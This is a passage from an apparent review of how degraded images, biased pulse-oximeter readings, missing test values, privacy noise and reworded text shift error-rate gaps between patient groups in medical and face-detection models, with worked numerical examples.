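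Both skin-type groups had higher error rates in dim light, but the gap between them was smaller. In bright scenes, the odds of an error were 9% higher for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin, compared with 3% higher in dim scenes.

Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, added three academic detectors and a stricter measure, which also checked whether each detector's boxes stayed in the same positions after corruption. All six detectors changed their output more for people with darker skin, and older people fared worse than middle-aged people throughout. The academic and commercial systems had similar disparities. Men, or people whom annotators perceived as masculine, fared worse in 19 of 24 combinations of detector and dataset. The researchers suggested that hair might make women's heads larger in the image, but could not test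 this.

Both benchmarks treated the detector's output on the clean photograph as the truth, so they measured changes in detections rather than TPR or FPR. If a detector misses a face in the clean photograph and again after corruption, the benchmark records no error. A group whose faces the detector already misses could therefore appear robust. The 2021 team marked the faces in 772 photographs by hand and found a correlation of 0.91 between their measure and a conventional precision score. That supports the measure overall, but not necessarily the size of the measured gaps between groups.

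More recently, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) measured both error rates directly in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*. They generated artificial faces, changed their contrast, brightness, blur, pose or resolution, and searched for each face in a gallery of 167. As images got worse, false matches became rarer and missed matches more common, especially with blur and low resolution.

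A fall in scores produces this pattern at a fixed threshold, because degraded faces look less similar to every face in the gallery. Both kinds of error were more common for women and Black people, and most common for Black women. But the faces were synthetic and software assigned their race and sex, so the error rates may not apply to real people.

### When signs of disease fade first

Suppose a model scores patients on signs of disease and adds 0.5 for those in group A, which would produce the earlier difference between groups A and C. If a corruption removes every sign of disease but leaves the added 0.5 and the spread of scores unchanged, sick patients score like healthy patients in the same group. The model then flags 15.9% of group A and 6.7% of group C, whether or not they are sick.

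The TPR gap has narrowed from 0.150 to 0.092, but the model now flags patients in group A 2.4 times as often for reasons unrelated to their health. A frozen model gives the demographic part the same weight as before, and that part matters more only because the rest is gone. A model retrained on corrupted images could also increase that weight, as in Khani and Liang's regression. Both effects occur only if demographic information survives the corruption.

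Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that information about race is hard to remove from chest X-rays. Their networks predicted patients' self-reported race with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, although radiologists generally cannot identify race from X-rays. Body-mass index, disease labels and breast density each predicted race far less well.

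Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested smaller images in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study. When they trained and tested networks at the same resolution, the AUCs for predicting race across the three racial groups were 0.97 to 0.98 at 512 × 512 pixels, 0.90 to 0.92 at 80 × 80, 0.72 to 0.74 at 16 × 16, and 0.63 to 0.66 at 4 × 4. Networks could still predict race after the team filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine texture, even when the radiologists on the team could not recognise the images as X-rays.

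In those tests, the networks could learn to use whatever information remained. A model already in use cannot do this, so the noise and blur tests, which changed only the test images, are more relevant to it. The AUC for detecting race was 0.93 to 0.94 on clean images. The published paper gives 0.74 to 0.80 with noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blur, while a table in the earlier version gives lower values, 0.64 to 0.72 and 0.59 to 0.64 respectively. On either set of figures, the networks could still detect race, but much less accurately.

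The disease signal would fade first only if diagnosis deteriorated faster than race prediction on the same images. Banerjee and colleagues expected that any image too poor to show a patient's race would also be too poor for reliable diagnosis. Their prediction is plausible, but it concerns the most extreme degradation and does not establish which signal fades faster under ordinary noise.

The strength of demographic information also varies by type of image. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to identify patients' groups in 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. The AUC for sex was 0.99 on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR but 0.64 on photographs of the retina. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could accurately predict age and sex, but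 not race, from ultrasound videos of the heart. The race predictions transferred poorly between hospitals and probably relied on other differences between the patient groups.

A model may not use demographic information even when it is available. Jones and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy, then trained disease models on these labels. Accuracy fell significantly only where networks could identify the groups with an AUC of at least 0.9, and the mislabelled group usually lost the most accuracy. When trained on the original labels, the models showed no significant tendency to encode more demographic information where more was available. The experiment corrupted labels, not images, but it suggests that a model uses a patient's group only if this helps it predict the training labels.

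If demographic information does cause gaps, removing it should narrow them. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tested three ways of preparing chest X-rays. Masking blacks out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them, cropping cuts the image to a rectangle around the lungs, and CLAHE increases local contrast. They trained disease models on MIMIC-CXR and then measured how well a new final layer could predict race from each model's internal features. The results on CheXpert, which they had not used for training, were:

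| Preparation | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Average difference in disease AUC between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| CLAHE | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which reduced racial information with little loss of accuracy. But across the methods in the table, removing more racial information did not consistently narrow the difference between races. Masking removed the most and left the difference unchanged, while CLAHE removed none and narrowed it. On MIMIC-CXR itself, cropping slightly widened the difference, from 0.033 to 0.035. All of these differences are in AUC, not in TPR or FPR.

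In *Drop the shortcuts*, an earlier study, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) used distortion as a remedy. They rotated, sheared, shrank and warped chest X-rays before training, hoping to disrupt demographic cues more than signs of disease. The distortions made race harder to predict. The AUC for identifying Black patients fell from 0.954 to 0.826, and the AUC for identifying Asian patients fell from 0.937 to 0.712. The AUC for predicting sex barely changed, from 0.992 to 0.986. The average AUC for radiological findings fell only from 0.744 to 0.724.

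Wang and colleagues also report smaller differences in error rate between groups. The average difference fell from 0.055 to 0.052 for race, from 0.208 to 0.179 for age and from 0.027 to 0.021 for sex. Proportionally, it fell most for sex, which the distortions had barely hidden, and least for race. The 95% intervals are much wider than any of these changes (for race, 0.010 to 0.100 before and 0.007 to 0.097 after), so the trial gives little evidence that hiding demographic cues narrowed the gaps. Researchers still dispute whether models that encode more demographic information have larger gaps.

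Repairing degraded images can also change error-rate gaps between groups. Hospitals increasingly use networks that reconstruct a clear image from a noisy one, partly by filling in patterns learned from earlier patients. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) added simulated low-dose noise to CheXpert images, repaired them with three types of network, and gave them to a disease model trained on the originals. The average AUC for 12 findings varied by only about 1% across noise levels.

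At the middle noise level, the researchers compared equalized-odds gaps on the repaired and original images for each of the 36 combinations of finding and repair network. The gap between the sexes changed significantly in eight combinations, widening in all of them. The gap between age groups changed significantly in 12, widening in four and narrowing in eight. No change was significant for race, where the estimates were imprecise. Most changes were modest, but some reached about 0.05, equivalent to five more missed cases per 100 sick patients in one group than in the other, or five more false alarms per 100 healthy ones. Because the comparison was with the original images, these changes combine the effects of the noise and the repair.

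## Experiments that corrupt medical images

Few researchers have deliberately corrupted medical images and compared error rates between groups of patients. Islam and colleagues provided an early example in 2023 by altering chest X-rays in controlled steps, and in 2026 Wohlrapp and colleagues measured the gaps between groups for simulated low-dose X-rays. Neither team published figures for how a gap in true positive rate changes over a full range of severities.

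### Altering X-rays in controlled steps

Islam and colleagues blurred each test image or changed its brightness, contrast, sharpness or gamma (changing gamma lightens or darkens mid-tones more than black or white). They applied each of the five changes at six severity levels, which produced 30 altered versions of the test set. Every change except blur could go in either direction, so an X-ray could become lighter or darker.

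The researchers trained disease models on 76,205 X-rays from CheXpert, then tested them on 38,240 other CheXpert X-rays and about 55,000 from MIMIC-CXR. Two of the four architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, are convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring pixels layer by layer. The other two, ViT and Swin, are transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. They compared White, Asian and Black patients, and women and men.

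As noted earlier, TPR and FPR moved together while AUC stayed mostly steady. The movement was larger for some findings than for others.

The changes in the gaps are hard to determine because the paper's only table of results by group covers unaltered images, and readers have to estimate the rest from plots. Islam and colleagues report that the tests can expose disparities for under-represented groups such as Black patients, but they do not state how much any gap changed.

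The plots also show only one severity level in each direction. The team chose to do this because performance kept moving the same way as the corruption got stronger. That is reasonable for a single group's error rate, but the gap between groups can widen and then narrow while both groups' TPRs fall steadily, as in the earlier example with normally distributed scores. A plot at one severity could therefore show either a wider or a narrower gap.

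The transformers kept much steadier TPRs and FPRs than the convolutional networks. Much of this advantage came from pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. ViT trained from random starting weights was far less robust. On clean CheXpert images, the two versions of ViT had AUCs that differed by at most 0.01 in any group, so a conventional test would not have revealed this difference in robustness.

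Training on images with random changes in gamma, contrast and brightness made DenseNet more robust, mainly to those same changes. ViT was still more robust overall, even to changes that were not used in training. For some architectures, however, training with these random changes worsened results for female patients.

Later work on retinal photographs supports the ranking of the architectures. In *Transformer-Based Deep Learning for Population-Scale Retinal Image Screening of Ophthalmic Disorders*, a ResNet lost the most accuracy and AUC when the lighting changed, and a vision transformer was steadier. These are overall results, so they do not show whether the transformer's error-rate gaps between groups were also steadier.

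Architecture and pretraining may affect how a gap responds to corruption more than whether a gap exists on clean images. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their comparison of race groups with 299 additional chest X-ray models, including some built on an encoder with random weights, and again found significant differences in FPR but not in AUC.

Islam and colleagues also studied 52,710 images of skin lesions, but their plots of TPR and FPR by patient group compare five collection sites instead of levels of corruption severity. The sites may differ in patients as well as cameras, so differences between them cannot be attributed to image quality alone. On uncorrupted images, the pretrained DenseNet had an AUC of 0.80 for middle-aged patients and 0.70 for older ones, while ViT had 0.84 and 0.82.

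### Low-dose X-rays and faster MRI scans

Wohlrapp and colleagues, whose tests of repaired X-rays are described earlier, simulated both low-dose X-rays and shortened MRI scans. They added noise to the X-rays as if the detector had received only 100,000, 10,000 or 3,000 photons; fewer photons mean more noise. They also removed part of the frequency data from each image in 501 MRI exams of patients with glioma, a brain tumour, as if the scanner had run 4, 8 or 16 times faster.

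Three types of network then restored the images. A U-Net minimised the average pixel error, a GAN learned to produce images that a second network could not distinguish from originals, and a diffusion model removed the degradation in small steps. The diagnostic models were trained only on original images and stayed frozen. Their thresholds gave roughly equal sensitivity and specificity on validation images.

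Although the average AUC for the 12 chest findings barely moved, some findings lost more than others. These are the AUCs after restoration by the U-Net:

| Finding | Original images | 100,000 photons | 10,000 photons | 3,000 photons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Lung lesion | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
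| Average of all 12 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Even before noise was added, the diagnostic model detected lung lesions and pneumothorax less well than consolidation. When the diffusion model repaired the noisy images, the AUC for pneumothorax stayed at 0.77 even at the highest noise level, so the drop in AUC depends on the repair method as well as the noise.

The team compared gaps only at the middle noise level, 10,000 photons, and only on restored images. The sex gap widened significantly in eight of the 36 combinations of finding and network, while the age gap widened significantly in four and narrowed significantly in eight. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in each set of 36. Because the team compared gaps at only one noise level, the results cannot show whether the gaps grow with noise.

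The median change in the sex gap, across X-ray and MRI tasks, was a rise of 24%. This sounds large because the starting gap was small:

| | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap on original images | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Median change after restoration | +24.1% | −1.9% | +3.3% |
| Median change with reweighting | +10.6% | 0.0% | +1.1% |
| Median change with an equalized-odds penalty | +7.6% | −2.0% | +0.5% |

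A 24% rise in the average sex gap of 0.05 adds 0.012, or roughly one more error per 100 patients in one sex than in the other. The same absolute rise would increase the age gap by only 7%. For most findings, the diagnostic models' gaps on original images were much larger than anything restoration added. The largest shifts, of about 0.05, are more serious because they would double the average sex gap.

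In the main text, Wohlrapp and colleagues define the gap as the larger of the TPR and FPR differences, but in the appendix they define it as the sum of the two. Under the second definition, a shift of 0.05 could be split between missed disease and false alarms.

Both definitions ignore the sign of the gap. If a model starts with nearly equal error rates for women and men, a change that favours either sex will increase the gap. Eight increases and no decreases therefore do not show that restoration consistently harmed one sex.

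No change in the race gap was significant, partly because some groups were very small. The smallest group, American Indian or Alaska Native, had only 176 of the 56,810 patients, and about a fifth of the data went into the test set. When the researchers merged the two smallest groups into "Other", some of the changes in the race gap became significant.

The MRI tests found no significant changes either, but only about 100 patients were available for testing, roughly 40 of them women. Tests on so few patients could easily miss a shift of 0.05. The simulation also started from finished images instead of raw scanner data and left out measurement noise.

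The last two rows of the table show attempts to fix the problem by retraining only the restoration networks. With reweighting, the network trained on every combination of age, sex and race equally often. The equalized-odds penalty increased the network's training loss when the frozen diagnostic model's error rates on the restored images differed between groups.

Both methods reduced the rise in the sex gap. The penalty did better, but its improvement of 16.5 percentage points amounts to only about 0.008 on a gap of 0.05, and the much larger age gap hardly changed. On MRI, the results were inconsistent, and the penalty lowered a standard measure of image fidelity by 7%. The effect may have been weak because the penalty equalised errors around a score of 0.5, while the evaluation used thresholds chosen on validation data. Wohlrapp and colleagues conclude that developers should work on the diagnostic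 model first.

### Predicting the effect of a real scanner

A different scanner changes many properties of an image at once, so its effect is harder to simulate than blur or a change in brightness. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated changes could predict what happens on real equipment.

One study trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one manufacturer, either Philips or IDC, and tested them on X-rays from the other. To make the scanner the main difference, it matched the two test sets on patients' ages and on how many had pneumonia. It then tried to predict the change in performance using only images from the scanners used for training.

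One method applied simple changes in gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness or blur, similar to those Islam and colleagues used. The other used counterfactual images, generated estimates of how the same patient's X-ray would have looked on the other scanner. A generative model encodes the original X-ray, switches the scanner label and rebuilds the image from the same code, so the patient's anatomy should stay largely the same.

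The researchers repeated the comparison with a change in patients' sex, with both changes together, and with mammography scanners. The table shows how well the predicted changes tracked the real ones. Rank agreement (Kendall's τ) is the share of pairs that the prediction orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

| Change | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple change | Rank agreement, generated images | Rank agreement, best simple change |
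|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | at most 0.36 |
| Scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | weaker | 0.53 | weaker |

The correlation of 0.93 overstates how precisely the method predicts the effect on a particular network. It comes from 18 networks, nine trained on each manufacturer's images. These networks are not independent because they share architectures and test sets. Performance fell on Philips images and rose on IDC images, so a method can achieve a high correlation largely by predicting the direction of each change.

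The rank agreement of 0.49 supports the same conclusion. The 18 networks form 153 pairs, 81 of which compare a network tested on Philips with one tested on IDC. A method that ordered all 81 correctly and guessed the other 72 would have an expected rank agreement of 81/153, or 0.53. The generated images are therefore good evidence of which scanner change will hurt performance, but not of which network's performance will drop most.

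The generated images also predicted the size of the fall on Philips better than the simple changes did, with an average error of 0.017 compared with 0.041 to 0.045. On IDC, blur did about as well as the generated images, with errors of 0.031 and 0.032. In mammography, the generated images predicted the direction correctly in 96% of cases but underestimated the size of the effect, and for one scanner they were hardly better than the simple changes.

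The simple methods had some disadvantages in this comparison. The networks had trained on images with random colour changes and blur, so they were already prepared for similar corruptions. The comparison also used only one severity for each change, and a different severity might have predicted the real effect better. The generative model had already trained on images from the target scanner, although without disease labels. It could not have predicted the effect of a scanner missing from its training data.

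Stammel and colleagues did not measure gaps between groups. They used AUC for mammography and, for X-rays, average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. A uniform shift in scores would change neither measure, even if it changed the gaps at a fixed threshold. Their results therefore don't show whether either kind of simulation can predict a change in fairness. Splitting their data by group would give only a rough answer, because the matched Philips test set contained only 121 images with pneumonia.

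### Unstable images and missed disease

Corruption can also help identify patients whose disease a model is likely to miss on the original image. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, rotated 42,918 test X-rays from MIMIC-CXR by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. They measured stability by how far each rotation moved the image's embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to represent the image, rather than by how much the disease score changed.

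They sorted the images into four groups of roughly equal size by how much the embedding moved, then tested three models on four findings with a threshold of 0.5. In the least stable quarter, recall (the true positive rate, or TPR) was 0.2 to 0.3 lower than in the more stable groups. The difference remained after they resampled the groups to have the same share of sick patients.

AUC showed the opposite pattern. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), one model's AUC was 0.82 in the most stable quarter and 0.94 in the least stable. Its average confidence for healthy patients was also higher in the least stable quarter, at 0.92 compared with 0.77. When healthy patients get very low scores, sick patients easily rank above them, even if many sick patients score below the threshold.

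Patients in the least stable quarter were younger than those in the most stable quarter (average age 54 compared with 65), and a larger share were Black (20% compared with 14%) or Hispanic or Latino (9% compared with 4%). Shu and colleagues do not report recall by demographic group, so their results don't show how much these unstable images contribute to the gaps.

Their figures allow a rough estimate. About 24% of White patients' images are in the least stable quarter, compared with 32% of Black patients' images and 39% of Hispanic or Latino patients' images. If recall is 0.25 lower in that quarter for every group, and sick patients are spread across the quarters in the same way as all patients, the difference in stability alone would lower recall by about 2 percentage points for Black patients and 4 for Hispanic or Latino patients, relative to White patients. Both assumptions could be wrong,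 particularly the second, because a younger group probably has less disease.

### Skin images and the problem of measuring skin tone

Recent studies of skin lesions have tested corruption and group differences separately. In *DVM-SLC*, random noise reduced performance more than blur, compression or changes in brightness, contrast or colour, but these results are for all patients together. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* used a corrupted test set drawn from a collection in which most patients have lighter skin. The paper includes no separate results for the three darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it reacts to the sun.

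Many skin datasets do not record skin tone, so researchers estimate it from the pixels. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) tested these estimates on synthetic images in which only the lighting changed. Methods that sampled small patches of skin had substantial errors that depended on the lighting. *CAMEO* (2026) describes the same problem in real photographs. It abandoned grouping patients by pixel colour after finding that many images in the "Dark" group were dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion itself.

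A stress test that darkens images and then re-estimates skin tone from the darkened versions could move patients from one group to another. The error-rate gap between groups might then change even if the model gave every patient the same result as before. To avoid this, researchers need to assign groups before altering the images, preferably from a direct measurement of the skin.

The size of the gap also depends on the number of groups. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) compared three networks using first three skin-tone groups and then six. With six groups, the TPR gap grew by 8 to 11 percentage points and the FPR gap by 8 to 13, although the images and models were the same. These increases are larger than the biggest shifts that Wohlrapp and colleagues found after noise and restoration. Some increase is expected because smaller groups have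 more extreme error rates by chance.

### Retinal images and quality checks

Corrupted images can cause many more dangerous errors in retinal screening than the change in AUC would indicate. When *RetinaGuard* (2026) degraded retinal photographs, the average AUC declined gradually, but the rate of errors that the study classed as unsafe reached 72% under severe blur. The system also estimated a lower risk for severely blurred images (0.125) than for clean ones (0.357), so staff would get little warning that its predictions had become unreliable.

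The type of corruption also determines which signs of disease disappear. In *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, changes in brightness and contrast altered the average AUC by at most 0.012, while blur and strong compression lowered it by 0.03 to 0.07. Sensor noise cut it to 0.539 on one dataset, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Noise hides microaneurysms, the smallest lesions in diabetic eye disease. A group with more early disease might therefore lose more detections under the same noise, but the published results do not compare groups.

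One defence is to check image quality before diagnosis. In *RetinaGuard*, a check that referred badly degraded images elsewhere cut the worst unsafe-error rate at one setting from 53.1% to 28.0%. But pass rates may differ between groups. *Retinograd-AI*, a tool that rates retinal images of people with inherited eye diseases, accepted 80.2% of images from White patients and 67.7% from Asian and mixed-ethnicity patients. It accepted 82.3% of images from women and 77.1% from men, but only 39.0% from children under 15.

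A quality check would therefore refer some groups more often. The TPR gap could narrow if a specialist promptly examined every referred patient, but it could widen if many of them never returned for another appointment, because their disease would go undetected.

Eyes On Eyecare's *Study demonstrates accuracy of new platform for comparing AI-based DR screening systems* (2026) reports that automated systems for diabetic retinopathy performed worse in the oldest age group, probably because of poor images. The evaluation used unaltered images, so other differences between older and younger patients could also explain the result.

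In *FOCUS*, Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested retinal models on ten datasets. They compared age and sex groups on three of the datasets and measured robustness to image quality on two of those three, using quality labels supplied with the data instead of simulated corruption. They report the group comparisons and the robustness results separately, so it is unclear whether the gap between age groups is larger among poor-quality images.

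Models with higher AUCs tended to have larger gaps in equal opportunity and equalized odds. This may be partly because a model with little ability to detect disease treats everyone similarly. General image-text models without task-specific training had an average AUC of 0.549 but a fairness score of 0.934, where higher is better. General image models with a classifier trained on top had an AUC of 0.828 and a fairness score of 0.899.

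The closest thing to a combined measure comes from research on face photographs. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *FairSAM*, who describe fairness under natural corruption as underexplored, define a "Corrupted Degradation Disparity":

degradation in a group = |performance on clean data − performance on corrupted data|

disparity = |degradation in group A − degradation in group B|

The definition measures clean performance on training data, where models usually do better than on new images, so the degradation includes some loss that corruption did not cause. The absolute values also hide the direction of the change. In the earlier example, lowering all scores by 1 reduced TPR by 0.341 in group A and 0.383 in group B, a disparity of 0.042, and widened the gap. Doubling the spread reduced TPR by 0.150 and 0.093, a larger disparity of 0.057, but narrowed the gap. If corruption raised one group's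 rate by 5 points and lowered the other's by 5, the disparity would be zero even though the signed gap had moved by 10 points.

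## Noise in patient records and clinical text

Measurements, coded history and clinical notes can be inaccurate before any researcher adds noise. Pulse oximeters, for example, tend to overstate blood oxygen more in Black patients than in White patients, so a model that uses their readings gets less accurate inputs for Black patients.

### When a sensor overstates oxygen

In December 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests, which measure oxygen directly. They focused on readings of 92% to 96%, which can look safe. According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), blood tests at the University of Michigan showed a true level below 88% in 12% of these measurements for Black patients and 4% for White patients. In a second group, from several hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6%. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors,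 describes the danger that a hospital may discharge a patient whose reading is 92% but whose blood oxygen is too low.

Sjoding and colleagues measured the share of reassuring oximeter readings taken when the patient's oxygen was actually low. This is different from the false-negative rate, which is calculated among everyone with low oxygen. The share rises with the sensor's error, but also with how common low oxygen is in the group, so a threefold difference does not mean that oximeters miss three times as many cases.

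Direct comparisons of the error still suggest that the problem is in the sensor. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the average error was 3.5 percentage points for White children and 4.3 for Black children. The sensor missed low oxygen in 5.8% of measurements from White children and 9.6% of those from Black children.

Other studies mostly agree that pulse oximeters are less accurate for Black patients than for White patients, but differ on how much. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found larger and more variable errors for Black patients on general wards in US veterans' hospitals. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* cites estimates of hidden low oxygen in 6.2% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter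 accuracy* lists several studies with two- or threefold differences, a study of infants with a much smaller one (9.2% and 7.7%), and one exception. A meta-analysis, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients, but found too little evidence to say how much this changes their outcomes.

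The FDA has proposed stricter tests for pulse oximeters but has not finalised them. Its non-binding draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends testing each new device on at least 150 healthy volunteers, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. The average error should differ between groups by less than 1.5 points when true oxygen saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse-oximeter guidance only as "under construction". In October 2026, Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the guidance was a second-tier priority for the coming fiscal year.

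Differences within those limits could still affect a model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts which patients will deteriorate, and its score rises by 0.2 for each percentage point that the oxygen reading drops. With accurate readings, two groups have the same scores as group A in the earlier example, averaging 0 for healthy patients and 2 for sick ones, with a spread of 1 and a threshold of 1. If the oximeter reads 1.5 points too high in one group, a true level of 90% is recorded as 91.5%, which lowers the score by 0.3. The average score of sick patients in that group falls from 2.0 to 1.7, so fewer of them reach the threshold.

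| Oximeter error in the affected group | TPR | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.921 |
| 1.5 points too high for everyone | 0.758 | 0.097 | 0.921 |
| 1.5 points too high for healthy patients, 3.5 for sick patients | 0.618 | 0.097 | 0.871 |

A uniform error of 1.5 points creates an 8-point TPR gap between two equally sick groups. The last row applies the draft's two limits, assuming that the sick patients are those with oxygen at or below 85%. The gap then reaches 22 points, and the model also ranks patients in the affected group less accurately.

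An audit could miss this problem if the hospital uses the oximeter to decide who had low oxygen, because patients with hidden low oxygen would count as healthy and not as missed cases. Adding equal noise to everyone's readings would not reveal the original error either, because the supposedly clean data already contain it.

One remedy is to set different target oximeter readings for Black and White patients. The review of skin pigmentation cites research in which a reading of 92% reliably indicated adequate oxygen in White patients, while Black patients needed a reading of 95%. But recorded race is only a rough guide to skin colour, so the FDA draft recommends assessing skin tone by eye and with an instrument.

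### Missing values

Studies of hidden low oxygen can include only patients who had an arterial blood test, and a reassuring oximeter reading gives doctors less reason to order one. Data are also missing selectively from other parts of medical records. Patients who cannot afford tests, live far from a clinic or often change hospitals tend to have fewer recorded results, and these circumstances are more common in some groups than in others.

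Many models need a number in every field, so developers replace missing values with estimates, which is called imputation. The simplest method inserts the average. This makes a sick patient without a test result look more like a typical patient, and if most patients are healthy, the sick patient's risk score usually falls.

Suppose a blood test supplies half the information in the score. The test and the rest of the record each add an average of 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. They vary independently and contribute equally to the spread, so complete records again give a TPR of 0.841 and an FPR of 0.159. The test is missing for 10% of patients in a well-tested group and 40% in a less-tested group, regardless of whether they are sick.

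| Value used for the missing test | TPR, untested patients | FPR, untested patients | TPR gap between groups | FPR gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the healthy average | 0.500 | 0.079 | +0.102 | +0.024 |
| 0.2, the average when 20% are sick | 0.611 | 0.129 | +0.069 | +0.009 |
| 0.5, the average when 50% are sick | 0.760 | 0.240 | +0.024 | −0.024 |

(Each gap is the well-tested group's rate minus the less-tested group's.)

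The same records are missing in all three rows, and the less-tested group has more missed disease in each, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the value the developer chose to fill in. Treating untested patients as healthy produces a TPR gap of 10 points. Filling in the average from a hospital where half the patients are sick reduces the gap to 2 points but also gives the less-tested group more false alarms.

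A better method estimates the missing result from the rest of the patient's record. These estimates still tend to be less extreme than the true values, much as Khani and Liang's regression pulled predictions towards the average. A missing test can also be informative, since doctors often order tests because they suspect disease. A model that learns to associate missing tests with lower risk may underestimate risk in a group whose tests are missing because of cost or distance.

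A stress test that deletes 20% of results from everyone shows how the same loss of data affects each group's error rates. To estimate the gap in practice, an auditor would need to reproduce each group's actual pattern of missing results, including which patients go untested. Using only complete records could give a misleading estimate, because people who have had every test may be sicker or have better access to care.

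### Noise added for privacy

Organisations sometimes add noise to records on purpose to protect privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect an algorithm's output. One way to provide it is to add normally distributed noise to the inputs before training. More noise gives stronger privacy.

Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, found that this noise can widen or narrow differences between groups, depending on the data. They measure how easily a group's sick and healthy members can be told apart using Chernoff information:

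C = −min over u between 0 and 1 of log ∫ P₀(x)^(1−u) × P₁(x)^u dx

Here P₀ is the distribution of the inputs among healthy people and P₁ is the distribution among sick people. The integral measures how much the two overlap. If the distributions are identical, the integral equals 1 and C is 0. As the overlap shrinks, C grows, and the best possible classifier makes fewer errors. Its error rate is at most e^(−C).

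For two normal curves with the same variance, C is the squared distance between their means divided by eight times the variance. Noise increases the variance and leaves the means alone:

C with noise = distance²/(8 × (variance + noise variance))

The Chernoff difference is the absolute difference between the C values of two groups. Nichani and colleagues give three numerical examples with groups P and Q. The table adds the TPRs that the same curves imply if each group has its own best threshold, midway between its two means.

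| Example | Noise variance | Chernoff difference | TPR, group P | TPR, group Q | TPR gap, P minus Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.26 → 3.89 | 1.000 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 0.918 | 0.00 → 0.08 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 11.10 → 0.00 | 0.820 → 0.796 | 1.000 → 0.796 | −0.18 → 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 4.89 → 2.10 | 0.999 → 0.982 | 0.798 → 0.666 | 0.20 → 0.32 |

In the first example, group Q's two means are close together and its curves are narrow, so a little noise makes the curves overlap much more, while group P barely changes. In the second, group Q starts with almost no errors, and noise raises its error rate to group P's level. Nichani and colleagues call this "free fairness" because, at some levels of accuracy, classifiers trained on noisy data were fairer than those trained on clean data. But noise removes the TPR gap in the table by lowering group Q's TPR, and group P's TPR also falls slightly.

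The third example is harder to interpret because the two measures disagree. The paper classes it as a case where privacy can help fairness because the Chernoff difference falls, yet the TPR gap grows by more than 11 points. The Chernoff difference reflects the ratio between error rates, while the TPR gap is an absolute difference. Group Q's miss rate is about 330 times group P's before the noise and 18 times afterwards. Nichani and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not equivalent to equal opportunity. A hospital counting missed patients would find more of them in both groups and a larger gap between the groups.

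The researchers also tested two real datasets, neither of them medical. In census data on income, the Chernoff difference between women and men stayed roughly constant as noise increased. In images of handwritten digits, where different digits represented the two groups, the difference fell steadily. In both tests, each group had its own classifier, trained on the noisy data. A single model with one threshold for all patients could produce different gaps.

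### Typos, extra spaces and tone

Free text can be reworded without changing its medical content. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' questions in nine ways and gave them to GPT-4, two versions of Llama-3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The questions came from 61 cancer cases and 147 posts on a Reddit medical forum, excluding conditions that affect only one sex. Another language model then extracted from each response whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should receive a test or other resource.

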